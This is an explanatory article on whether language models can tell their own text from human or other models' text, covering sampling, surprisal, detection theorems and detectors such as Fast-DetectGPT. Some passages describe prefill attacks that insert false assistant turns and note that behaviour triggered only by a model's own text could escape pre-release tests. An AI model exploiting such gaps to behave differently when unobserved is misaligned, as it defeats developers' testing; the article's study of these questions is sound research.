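# Can language models tell their own text from human text, and why it matters

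## What does it mean for a text to be a model's own?

Self-recognition is a large language model's ability to distinguish text it wrote from text that came from somewhere else. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text and adding it to their input, so halfway through a long answer, most of a model's input is its own writing. Researchers want to know whether a model can detect this, and whether its behaviour changes when it does. This matters for fairness because people use models to grade text that the same models may have written. It also matters for safety because a test that uses somebody else's text could miss behaviour that appears only when the input is the model's own.

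"Own text" needs a definition first, and a workable one has to start from how the text comes about.

### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken* that the model's computation is deterministic under controlled conditions, so the same tokens produce the same probabilities and the randomness comes from the draw.

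In this invented example, a model with a tiny vocabulary has to continue "The soup". It gives "was" a probability of 0.8, "tasted" 0.15 and "had" 0.05. After "The soup was", it gives "hot" 0.5, "cold" 0.25, "good" 0.125 and "salty" 0.125. After "The soup was cold", it gives a full stop 0.5, "and" 0.25 and "but" 0.25. Suppose the model samples from these probabilities and produces "The soup was cold."

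Two quantities describe each step. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Entropy is the surprisal the model expects before the draw, averaged over its own probabilities. Both come from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

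surprisal(x) = −log p(x)

entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the word after "The soup was", the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.125 × 2.08 + 0.125 × 2.08, or about 1.21 nats. Subtracting entropy from surprisal gives the excess surprisal, which measures how much more surprising the token was than the average under the model's predictions.

| Text so far | Token drawn | Probability | Surprisal | Entropy | Excess surprisal |
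|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup | was | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| The soup was | cold | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.21 | +0.17 |
| The soup was cold | . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.04 | −0.35 |

At the middle step, "hot" would have had an excess of −0.52 and "salty" one of +0.87. Over many draws from the model's own probabilities, these excesses average out to zero, because the expected surprisal of text that a model samples equals the model's entropy (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*). If a person writes "salty" more often than the model predicts, the excesses will no longer average out. The mathematics of telling two sources apart builds on such imbalances.

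The cancelling only works if the software samples from the probabilities exactly as the model computed them, and often it doesn't. One common adjustment is temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. At temperature 0.5, "hot" rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and "salty" falls below 0.05. At temperature 2, "hot" falls to 0.37 and "salty" rises to 0.18. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the most probable token every time.

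Another adjustment cuts off unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2, the software always keeps two candidates, so it chooses between "was" and "tasted" after "The soup", and then between "hot" and "cold". With p = 0.7, only "was" remains at the earlier step, while "hot" and "cold" both remain at the later one.

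Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p sampling after looking at what GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote without it. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a news story about unicorns, they got the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they sampled from the full probabilities, the story wandered off into gibberish. They attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together get sampled too often. GPT-2 also assigned text sampled this way a lower probability than human text. So a model's own text depends on how the software selects tokens, and the model may not assign that text a high probability.

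The settings also affect later measurements of surprisal. If the soup model writes at temperature 0.5 and its unadjusted probabilities are used to score the text, the average surprisal after "The soup was" is about 0.95 nats, lower than the 1.21 nats of entropy in the unadjusted distribution. Outsiders can't always choose these settings any more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature, top-k or top-p on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, can return an error.

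### Base models, chat models and the assistant's turn

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of a large body of text. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that it never encounters the consequences of its own output during that training, so it has no reason to treat that output differently from other text. A post-trained model has been trained further, through imitation, preferences or reinforcement learning, to act as an assistant. This training typically applies only to the assistant's side of the dialogue, so the model could come to treat the assistant's words differently from everyone else's.

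To the model, a chat is still one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains how software converts a list of messages into that sequence and adds role markers, which show whether the system, the user or the assistant wrote each message. (The system message contains standing instructions and usually comes first.) The markers are a convention, and two chat models built on the same base model can use different ones. But if the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

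Anyone who controls the input can also attach a role marker to any text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. A prefill is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn as if the model had written it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer starts the answer to a multiple-choice question with "The answer is (", and the model supplies the letter.

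Anthropic uses "prefill" only for text at the very end of the input, which its models after the Claude 4.5 generation don't accept. Researchers use the word more loosely. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also apply it to false reasoning, a false opening to the answer, and a whole false earlier turn. They first establish what the model prefers, such as Claude Opus 4.5's preference for indie games over blockbusters. Then they insert an assistant turn that argues for blockbusters and ask for a final answer. In the example they print, the model went back to indie games.

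### Why a model can't just remember

Some teachers have pasted student essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it wrote them, perhaps because people remember writing things. The blogger n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, recalls a Texas A&M professor who gave several students zeroes because ChatGPT had labeled their papers as its own. ChatGPT had no way to check, because writing a text doesn't change the model's parameters, and the model keeps no record of the text once the conversation is gone.

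Even within a conversation, a model has less continuity than it seems to. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the entire history again with every request, and the model reads its earlier replies as part of the input. The model builds up internal state as it reads, and software often stores that state to save time. But *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) points out that, for a fixed model and deterministic arithmetic, this state depends only on the token sequence. It contains no separate record of who wrote the tokens, so it would be identical if a person had typed the same ones in the same places.

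Some record of authorship can exist outside the model. For example, Anthropic's servers reject a request to Claude Fable 5.2 if a developer has edited an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. But the provider's software runs that check, and the model has to judge whether it wrote a text from the tokens it gets. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for models, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution".

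This leaves the model to infer authorship from the text itself or from what surrounds it. If a passage is pasted alone into a new chat, the model has only its content and style to go on. If the passage follows its original prompt, the model has more evidence, because in reading the prompt it again computes what it would have been inclined to write, and it can compare the text with that. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models do something like this, checking their internal activations to see whether the words fit a prior intention.

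An experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey shows why the definition should include the context. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, to describe haggis, and kept the first few tokens of its answer, "Haggis is". They then started a new conversation with the prompt "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and put those same tokens at the start of the assistant's turn. The words were the model's by any ordinary standard, but it had not produced them in reply to that prompt. When the researchers asked whether the opening was a prefill, the model correctly said yes.

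A model's own text, also called on-policy text, is text sampled from the model that is now reading it, in the context where it was produced. All other text is foreign, or off-policy, including the same model's words moved to another conversation. Many experiments use a looser definition that counts any text the model once generated as its own, so it's worth checking which definition a given result relies on.

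### Recognised against what, and by whom?

Researchers can compare a model's own text with human writing, with other models' writing, or, in an ongoing conversation, with turns that somebody inserted under the model's name. Results on one comparison don't carry over to the others. n8programs gave a range of models 100 passages, half human and half machine-written, and asked which were which. GPT-4 scored 52%, close to chance, GPT-4.1 scored 71%, and GPT and Claude models from early 2026 scored above 90%. (Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, suggested the study and supplied the computing credits.) The models had to spot machine writing in general, not pick out their own.

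*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could identify which of the ten had written a given text. Their accuracy was between 10% and 11%, and blind guessing gives 10%. At least 94% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, whoever the author was. GPT-4.1 was one of the ten, so it could tell machine text from human text somewhat better than chance but could not tell the models' texts apart. The haggis case shows that a turn can genuinely match a model's style and still have been inserted.

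What counts as recognition also matters. An outside detector is a program or statistical test that sorts texts without asking the model anything. Explicit recognition means that the model answers correctly when asked whether it wrote a text. Implicit recognition means that the model's predictions or behaviour differ on its own text when nobody has raised the question. "Recognition" may be too strong a word for the implicit case, since a model could meet the definition without making anything like a judgement about authorship.

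Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method for marking text through word choices that hardly matter, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". A secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, in place of an ordinary random number. Anyone with the key can check a long passage for the resulting pattern, but the text looks like any other to a reader without it. The key is used to pick the word after the model has computed its probabilities, so detecting the watermark is no evidence that the model could identify the text.

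Asvin G. and Lindsey found implicit recognition in five post-trained models without asking them about authorship. Each model read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from the other four, and each had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Together with the failure that Bai and colleagues found, this suggests that models register more than they can report, though only tentatively, because the two studies used different models and texts.

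Wang and colleagues took both measurements on one model, Claude Opus 4.5. After false earlier turns, the model returned to its original preference in 28% of trials while still answering that the inserted words were its own. With false openings to the answer, the opposite mismatch was more common, and in 28% of trials the model identified the insertion but went along with it anyway. Neither measurement can therefore replace the other. The reversals without recognition in the model's answers are also ambiguous evidence, because a model might drop an inserted opinion just because it favours the opposite one, whoever wrote the words.

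This affects how developers test models. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's last response and has an unreleased model write a new one. In a conversation with several exchanges, the older model wrote the earlier assistant turns, so the only text of its own that the new model reads is the reply it is writing. After release, it may run for hours on a transcript full of its own words. If those words can act as a trigger, a feature of the input that switches a model from one pattern of behaviour to another, then a test on human text or another model's text is unlikely to set it off.

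## Does sampling leave a trace in principle?

A model can recognise its own text only if that text differs from other text. Anyone who knows the probabilities of both sources can use statistics to calculate exactly how large the difference must be and how much text it takes to notice it. The human source, p, and the model, q, each give every possible next token a probability, given the text so far.

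### The likelihood-ratio test

Suppose a text came from p or from q, with even odds beforehand. For each token, divide the probability under p by the probability under q and take the logarithm. A positive result is evidence for a human author, and a negative one is evidence for the model. The sum over the whole text is the log-likelihood ratio:

evidence for a human author = Σ log [p(x) / q(x)]

A sum of about 4.6 nats corresponds to odds of 100 to 1, because e^4.6 is about 100. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same text catches more machine writing at the same rate of false alarms.

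On human text, the average evidence per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

On the model's samples, the average evidence for the model is KL(q||p), which usually differs slightly from KL(p||q). Both are zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. A perfect model therefore leaves no trace, however long its text is. If the model keeps making errors as it writes, evidence builds up, and a long enough text can be identified as the model's.

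*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) applies this test to language models. If the false-alarm rate is fixed and tokens are treated as independent, the chance of missing a machine text of n tokens shrinks roughly as e^(−n × KL(p||q)). The paper also uses the standard identity KL(p||q) = H(p,q) − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the human source and H(p,q), the cross-entropy, is the average surprisal of human text under the model. Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy but can't change H(p), so training a model to predict better also makes its samples harder to detect.

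An example with only two tokens, A and B, shows how much text it can take to identify the author. The human writes A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the model writes them 80% and 20% of the time, regardless of the preceding tokens. Each A adds −0.134 nats of evidence for a human author, and each B adds +0.405. Human text therefore gives an average of 0.0282 nats per token in favor of a human author, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 163 tokens on average. The model's text gives an average of 0.0257 nats per token in favor of the model, so reaching the same odds takes about 179.

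Individual texts vary around these averages. After 163 tokens, about 7% of human texts would still look more like the model's, and about 6% of the model's texts would look more like human ones. If the model improved to 75% and 25%, halving its error, about 720 tokens would be needed instead of 163.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

In 2023 two groups at the University of Maryland drew opposite lessons from this kind of mathematics. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a ceiling on every possible detector. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ceiling depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of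 texts:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 between human and machine text, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89. The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better models come closer to human text. To support this, Sadasivan and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of four sizes with web text and found that the estimated TV fell as the models grew. They had to merge the vocabulary into five groups of tokens to estimate it.

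Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the distance grows with the amount of text. If someone collects n independent samples from one source, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. For a TV of δ on one sample and a target AUROC of ε, the number of samples required grows as

(1/δ²) × log [1/(1 − ε)]

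Detection needs more samples when they depend on one another, but with enough of them it is still possible for any δ above zero. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one.

Both theorems are correct, and they rest on the same inequality. In the two-token example, the TV for a single token is 0.1, so no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.595. For 163 tokens, the TV is about 0.86 and the upper bound on AUROC is 0.99. The disagreement is about which situation matters. Sadasivan and colleagues worried about cases like a teacher with one short essay, while Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind a social media account with many posts. A model that has worked for hours on its own transcript is closer to the social media case.

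The assumption about better models looks weaker than it did in 2023. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's entropy during generation to its average surprisal on human text. The two would be equal if the model matched the human source. The entropy was higher, and for encyclopedia articles and stories the gap barely shrank as models grew. At a typical fitted rate, reducing it tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster for code. It is a different measure from TV, but it can exist only if the two sources differ.

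Neither theorem supplies a working detector, though. The ideal test needs the exact probabilities of the human source, and nobody has those.

### A cue that needs only the model

Excess surprisal (surprisal minus entropy) needs only q, so a model that reads a text computes everything required to work it out. As the previous section explained, the excess averages zero on text sampled at temperature 1. On human text the average is

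H(p,q) − H(q) = H(p) − H(q) + KL(p||q)

In the two-token example, H(p) is 0.611, H(q) is 0.500 and the KL divergence is 0.028, so human text has an average excess surprisal of 0.139 nats per token. That is about five times the KL divergence, but it isn't five times as much evidence, because excess surprisal also varies more from token to token, with −0.28 for each A and +1.11 for each B. With only two possible tokens and no context, both tests only count the Bs, so they're equally good.

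In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved that as a text sampled from a model gets longer, its log-perplexity (average surprisal per token) converges to the average entropy of the model's predictions along that text. They call the texts that meet this condition the model's typical set. The textbook version of this result, set out in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and that one long sample is representative of the rest. The newer proof assumes only a limit on how surprising a single token can be.

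Mudireddy and colleagues then ran outside texts through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A *Harper's Magazine* article and a passage by ChatGPT both had an average surprisal several standard deviations above the entropy. The set-up may explain part of that gap, because the researchers calculated entropy over roughly the 100 most likely tokens, which lowers it, while the outside texts could contain rarer ones. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* fell below the entropy, apparently because the model had memorised them.

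So a long text outside the typical set probably isn't the model's own, but it isn't necessarily human, as the ChatGPT passage shows. A text inside the set could still be someone else's, because the theorem shows only that the model's own long texts probably fall there. Mudireddy and colleagues point out that the set is a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts, so one picked at random would almost certainly fall outside it. But people don't write by picking grammatical texts at random, so their writing could fall inside the set.

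### Why a well-calibrated model hides this cue

In the formula for human text, the KL divergence is never negative, but H(p) − H(q) can be. If the model is less certain than the human source, so that H(q) exceeds H(p) by exactly the KL divergence, the two terms cancel. Ordinary training pushes a model towards that point.

To see why, imagine adjusting only the model's overall confidence. Raise each probability to the power b and rescale so that they add up to 1. This is what temperature does, with b equal to one divided by the temperature. The average surprisal of human text is then

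L(b) = −b Σ p(x) log q(x) + log Σ q(x)^b

and its slope at b = 1 is H(p,q) − H(q), the average excess surprisal on human text. (The same derivative, in a more general form, appears in a proof by Cao and colleagues.) If the excess is positive, the model is overconfident and could improve its predictions by spreading its probabilities out. If it's negative, the model should sharpen them. Once no such change helps, the excess on human text is zero, just as it is on the model's own.

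Excess surprisal can be zero even when a model is wrong about language. The soup model from the previous section gave "good" and "salty" a probability of 0.125 each. Suppose people write "salty" 20% of the time and "good" 5%, and the model is right about the other words. The two words have the same surprisal under the model, so replacing "good" with "salty" doesn't change the average, and the excess stays at zero. The likelihood-ratio test still detects the trace that excess surprisal misses, gaining about 0.048 nats from each such word choice, more than in the two-token example.

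This is calibration on human text. Cao and colleagues define calibration using the entropy of the model's own generated text, which can behave differently. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reports that GPT-2's entropy rises as it generates text, whereas a perfectly calibrated model's would stay level. Small errors take the model into contexts unlike its training text, where it makes further errors. The surprisal of its later tokens rises on average, but its entropy rises equally, so the average excess of surprisal over entropy remains zero. A reader who tracked only raw surprisal might notice the rise.

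Post-training can restore the cue. In Cao and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered entropy and raised the average surprisal of human text, though the size of the effect varied between model families. In the two-token example, a model that matches the human 70% and 30% has zero excess surprisal on human text. If further training moves it to 80% and 20%, human text averages +0.139, while the model's own samples at temperature 1 still average zero.

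### What a lower temperature does

A model reading text it generated at low temperature can compare that text with its unadjusted probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 changes the two-token model's probabilities from 80% and 20% to about 94% and 6%. The table uses the unadjusted probabilities to calculate excess surprisal. Its last column gives the average length of text the ideal test needs to tell each writer from the human source.

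| Writer | Share of A | Average excess surprisal (nats) | Tokens for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human source | 70% | +0.139 | – |
| Model, temperature 1 | 80% | 0 | 179 |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 94% | −0.196 | 25 |
| Model, temperature 1.64 | 70% | +0.139 | never |

Sampling at a lower temperature makes the text more predictable than the model's probabilities imply. This cue works even for a perfectly calibrated model, whose excess on human text would be zero. The last row is an artefact of the two-token vocabulary, which leaves only one probability to get right, so a single temperature setting can correct it. With a real vocabulary, temperature can correct the overall confidence but leave the other errors in place.

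In *DMAP*, Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026) give a finer test that also needs only the model. At each position in the text, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the candidate tokens, most probable first, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. They then mark a random point within the stretch of the token that appeared. They proved that if the text was sampled from the model at temperature 1, the points are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A test for evenness can therefore rule out a claimed source without any knowledge of human language.

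Adjusted sampling changes the pattern of points in recognisable ways. With top-p sampling at 0.8, the density of points is flat up to 0.8 and then drops sharply. Top-k sampling gives a gentler slope, and a lower temperature gives a smooth tilt towards the likely end. If the reader applies the same adjustment before drawing the ruler, the points are even again. The trace is therefore a mismatch between the probabilities used to produce the text and those used to read it. Sampling settings also matter a great deal in practice. Kempton and colleagues found that three well-known detectors did worse than chance on unadjusted samples from base models.

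### Could a good predictor spot its own samples?

A tempting argument concludes that a good enough predictor could never recognise its own writing. Suppose it could. Mix human texts and model samples in equal numbers, and let D(x) be an ideal discriminator's probability that text x is human. Bayes' rule gives D = p/(p + q), which rearranges to

p(x) = q(x) × D(x) / [1 − D(x)]

The model could therefore use its own discriminator to correct its predictions. In the two-token example, D is 0.467 for A and 0.6 for B. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.467/0.533 gives 0.7, and multiplying 0.2 by 0.6/0.4 gives 0.3, which are the human probabilities. On this argument, a model that can spot its own samples could still predict better. Training for prediction should improve its predictions until D is one half everywhere.

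The algebra is right, but it describes whole texts, and a model predicts one token at a time. To correct the probability of the next token, the model would need the average of D/(1 − D) over everything it might write afterwards. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible continuations of 100 tokens. Cao and colleagues describe the same obstacle for another whole-text correction, a temperature applied to entire sequences. This correction would calibrate a model without making its predictions worse, but nobody can compute it. They proved that a token-by-token substitute exists if another model can predict future entropy, but it would need a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, and they call it impractical.

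Even a correction that was easy to compute might barely improve the model's predictions. In the two-token example, an ideal discriminator reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 163 tokens, but the correction would improve each prediction by only 0.028 nats on average. A model can therefore predict almost as well as possible and still leave an obvious trace in a long text.

The argument also assumes that the model has had a chance to learn the discriminator. But every context in pretraining comes from somebody else, so the model has no examples of its own text to learn from. This is a separate reason to doubt that base models learn to recognise their own text, since the ability may never have formed. A model might still learn to register unusually predictable text for other reasons, and that could carry over to its own text.

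Post-training removes the argument's main premise, because matching human text is no longer the goal. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Imprint*, worked out what an idealised version of the process does to a text's probability:

log q_tuned(x) − log q_base(x) = R(x)/λ + V(x) − C

R is the reward for responses that people prefer, V is the quality standard implicit in the example answers, C is a constant, and λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Training makes text that scores well on R and V more probable, whether or not people write that way. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities can then be evidence of authorship.

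Wu and colleagues proved that, for long texts, a detector based on this difference does at least as well as Fast-DetectGPT, a leading method that uses one model's probabilities. The proof assumes that the base model gives human and machine text nearly the same average log-probability per token, and that the tuned model gives machine text a higher average by a fixed margin. The second assumption implies that the tuned model's text carries a trace, so the theorem is about how best to use that trace. An outside detector can run both models, but a tuned model reading its own transcript has no separate copy of its base model. It would need to have retained information about what ordinary text looks like, or else rely on cues such as excess surprisal.

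## What traces do real models leave in their text?

A model's text can differ from human text because of how the software picks tokens, because small errors build up as the model writes, or because post-training changed what the model tends to produce. Each model also has its own habits, which distinguish it from other models as well as from people. A single text may carry all of these traces, and some of the best-known research on detecting machine text confused them.

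### What the sampling settings leave out

Top-k sampling makes some texts impossible to generate. If the software keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it can never produce a lower-ranked one, though people regularly use such tokens. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (Sasse, Barham and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to define recoverability, the share of a text's tokens that a given sampling rule could have produced. If 25 tokens in a 500-token passage fall outside the model's top 40, the passage's recoverability at k = 40 is 0.95.

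They gave two models the openings of human texts from six collections, ranging from tweets to scientific papers, and compared the output with the originals. They measured the difference by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. For LLaMA, a base model, recoverability at k = 40 separated machine from human text better than any other measure they tried, with an average distance of 0.52 against 0.47 for average surprisal. It worked even on text generated with other sampling rules, such as top-p. For Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, average surprisal did better (0.86 against 0.77), so the chat model's text was easier to distinguish by its overall predictability than by its lack of rare tokens.

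A low temperature can also cause repetition, a cruder trace. A phrase that has just appeared becomes more probable, so software that always picks the most probable continuation can get stuck repeating it. This happened in Holtzman and colleagues' unicorn story.

Chat models show much less of this. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which sampling rule had produced a response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy was only 59.6% at telling ordinary sampling from always taking the top token, where guessing gives 50%, and it couldn't tell ordinary sampling from top-k at all. This is probably because one token is usually much more likely than the rest in a chat model, so most rules pick the same one. The classifier used only the words, so a test that uses the model's probabilities, like the one by Kempton and colleagues,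 could find more.

### Errors that build up

GPT-2's entropy drifts upwards as its errors build up. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* measures this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal and is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human web text and 61.2 in its own long generations, a rise in average surprisal from about 3.2 to 4.1 nats per token.

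Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer base models. They gave each model 128 tokens of a human text and had it generate up to 1,024 more. Average surprisal stayed level or fell slightly over the course of the human originals, but entropy kept rising in the models' continuations.

Their explanation is that a model goes off course when it produces a token it saw only once in training, because it has learned very little about what follows. In a simplified version of this account, the chance of producing such a token shrinks as

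m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the amount of training data and α describes how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare. For the stories in their tests α was about 1.1, so ten times as much data would reduce the chance by only about a fifth. For computer code α was 1.5, and the same increase would more than halve it. This fits the slow improvement they measured on prose and the faster improvement on code, although three datasets are not many to fit a theory to.

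Drift takes time to appear because the model's entropy starts close to its average surprisal on human text. Developers can suppress it with a lower temperature or truncation, but the text then lacks the rare choices that people make, which is also a trace.

### What post-training narrows

Chat models write long, coherent answers without drifting in this way. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied what makes this possible by comparing base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. On their own text, the RLHF models gave their top-ranked token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models' average was well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. On human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

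A post-trained model's predictions differ considerably depending on whether it is reading its own text or a person's. This could happen without the model recognizing its own text, because that text is easier to predict. But low diversity can't be the whole explanation, because a base model remained less confident than the RLHF model even on text the base model had written by always choosing the most probable token.

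The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned them with software that biologists use for genetic sequences. They chose the sampling settings so that the base and RLHF answers had a similar variety of short word sequences. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt still appeared in 60% of the RLHF answers, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about the length of a sentence.

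Li and colleagues call a recurring passage an anchor span if it is at least 30 characters long and appears at the same place in at least 20% of the aligned answers. When they asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of the RLHF answers contained the same long phrases in the same order, while the text between them varied freely. For a prompt about gene editing, the base model's answers had no anchor spans, even with a more restrictive sampling setting.

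They interpret the spans as an implicit blueprint. A model can write a long, coherent answer only if it can roughly predict what it will write later, and fixed phrases make that easier. In support, they predicted the next few tokens more accurately from an RLHF model's internal state than from a base model's. But the RLHF text was more predictable to begin with, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

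An outside reader needs many answers to the same prompt to identify an anchor span, but the model that wrote an answer can compute which phrases it was likely to use.

Model text also varies less in grammar than human text. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave chat models the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles or the first 180 words of news stories and had them write the rest. For a forum where people explain things in simple terms, they supplied only the question. They then compared reading difficulty and several measures of sentence structure. In nearly every comparison, the models' scores varied less than the human ones, and very complex sentences were rarer. The exception was the depth of sentence structure in the forum answers, which varied about as much as in the human answers.

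The models generated text at temperature 1, so a lowered temperature doesn't explain the narrowing. Part of it may come from comparing a single model with the thousands of people who wrote the human texts. Ju and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results can't show how much of the narrowing post-training caused.

An experiment by Kempton and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They had found that chat models' text contained too many tokens to which a small outside model assigned a high probability, while base models' text contained too many to which it assigned a low one. They then trained Pythia, a family of base models, on three sets of answers to the same questions: one written by people, one by Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, and one by Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7. All the trained models shifted towards likelier tokens, but only those trained on the temperature-0.7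 answers overused them. The Pythia models' own text was generated without any temperature adjustment. Some of what looks like a trace of post-training may therefore be a trace of how the training data was sampled.

### Habits of one model

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell apart text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model to the same prompts, trained the classifier on 10,000 of each model's responses and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

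Much of the signal is in the choice of words. When the researchers shuffled the words of each response, accuracy barely fell, and the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. Content also matters, because accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had reworded or translated the responses. For example, GPT-4o tended to explain things in depth, while Claude was more concise. In a test with four smaller chat models, asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

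Related models are harder to separate. Among four sizes of the chat model Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it told the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its chat version 96.8% of the time, so post-training changed that model's writing more than a change of size did.

The ten models Bai and colleagues tested did no better than chance at a similar task, so the models may have missed strong evidence that a trained classifier can find.

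### How Fast-DetectGPT works

Some detectors need no training examples and work directly from a language model's probabilities. A leading one comes from Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*. It runs a text through a language model and, at each position, draws 10,000 alternative tokens from the model's prediction, always keeping the real text up to that point. It then compares the log-probability of the actual text with the average for the alternatives:

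score = (log-probability of the text − average for the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

A high score means the writer picked more likely tokens than the model would have picked on average. If the same model draws and scores the alternatives, the software can skip the draws and calculate the average exactly, since it equals the negative of the total entropy. The numerator is then the total excess surprisal with its sign reversed.

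In the earlier example, "The soup was cold.", the total surprisal is 2.30 nats and the total entropy is 2.87. The standard deviation is 1.05, which gives a score of 0.54. If the writer had chosen "salty" and the probabilities for the full stop were the same, the score would be −0.12. Three tokens are far too few to tell whether a model wrote the text, but the differences add up over a longer text.

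Bao and colleagues reported scores of about 3 for machine text and about 0 for human text. When the source model did the scoring, the average AUROC was 0.99 on text from five base models. They concluded that machines tend to use statistically likely words, whereas people choose words to express a meaning.

That can't be the explanation for base models. Text sampled from a model at temperature 1 has an average excess surprisal of zero under that model, so its average score should be near 0 as well. Kempton and colleagues found out what had probably gone wrong. A widely used Hugging Face library applied top-k sampling with k = 50 by default, and most of the leading studies of such detectors, including Bao and colleagues', had apparently left it on while reporting unadjusted samples. They re-ran Fast-DetectGPT on newer base models, scoring the text with a model other than the one that wrote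 it, and got these AUROCs:

| Base model | News, k = 50 | News, unadjusted | Stories, k = 50 | Stories, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Without top-k, Fast-DetectGPT usually scored human text higher than machine text. Its AUROC of 0.20 is as far from chance as 0.80 would be, so the unadjusted machine text carried a clear trace. That trace lowered the score because one base model's samples contain many tokens to which another assigns low probability. Fast-DetectGPT can't use this trace because it always treats a high score as the sign of a machine.

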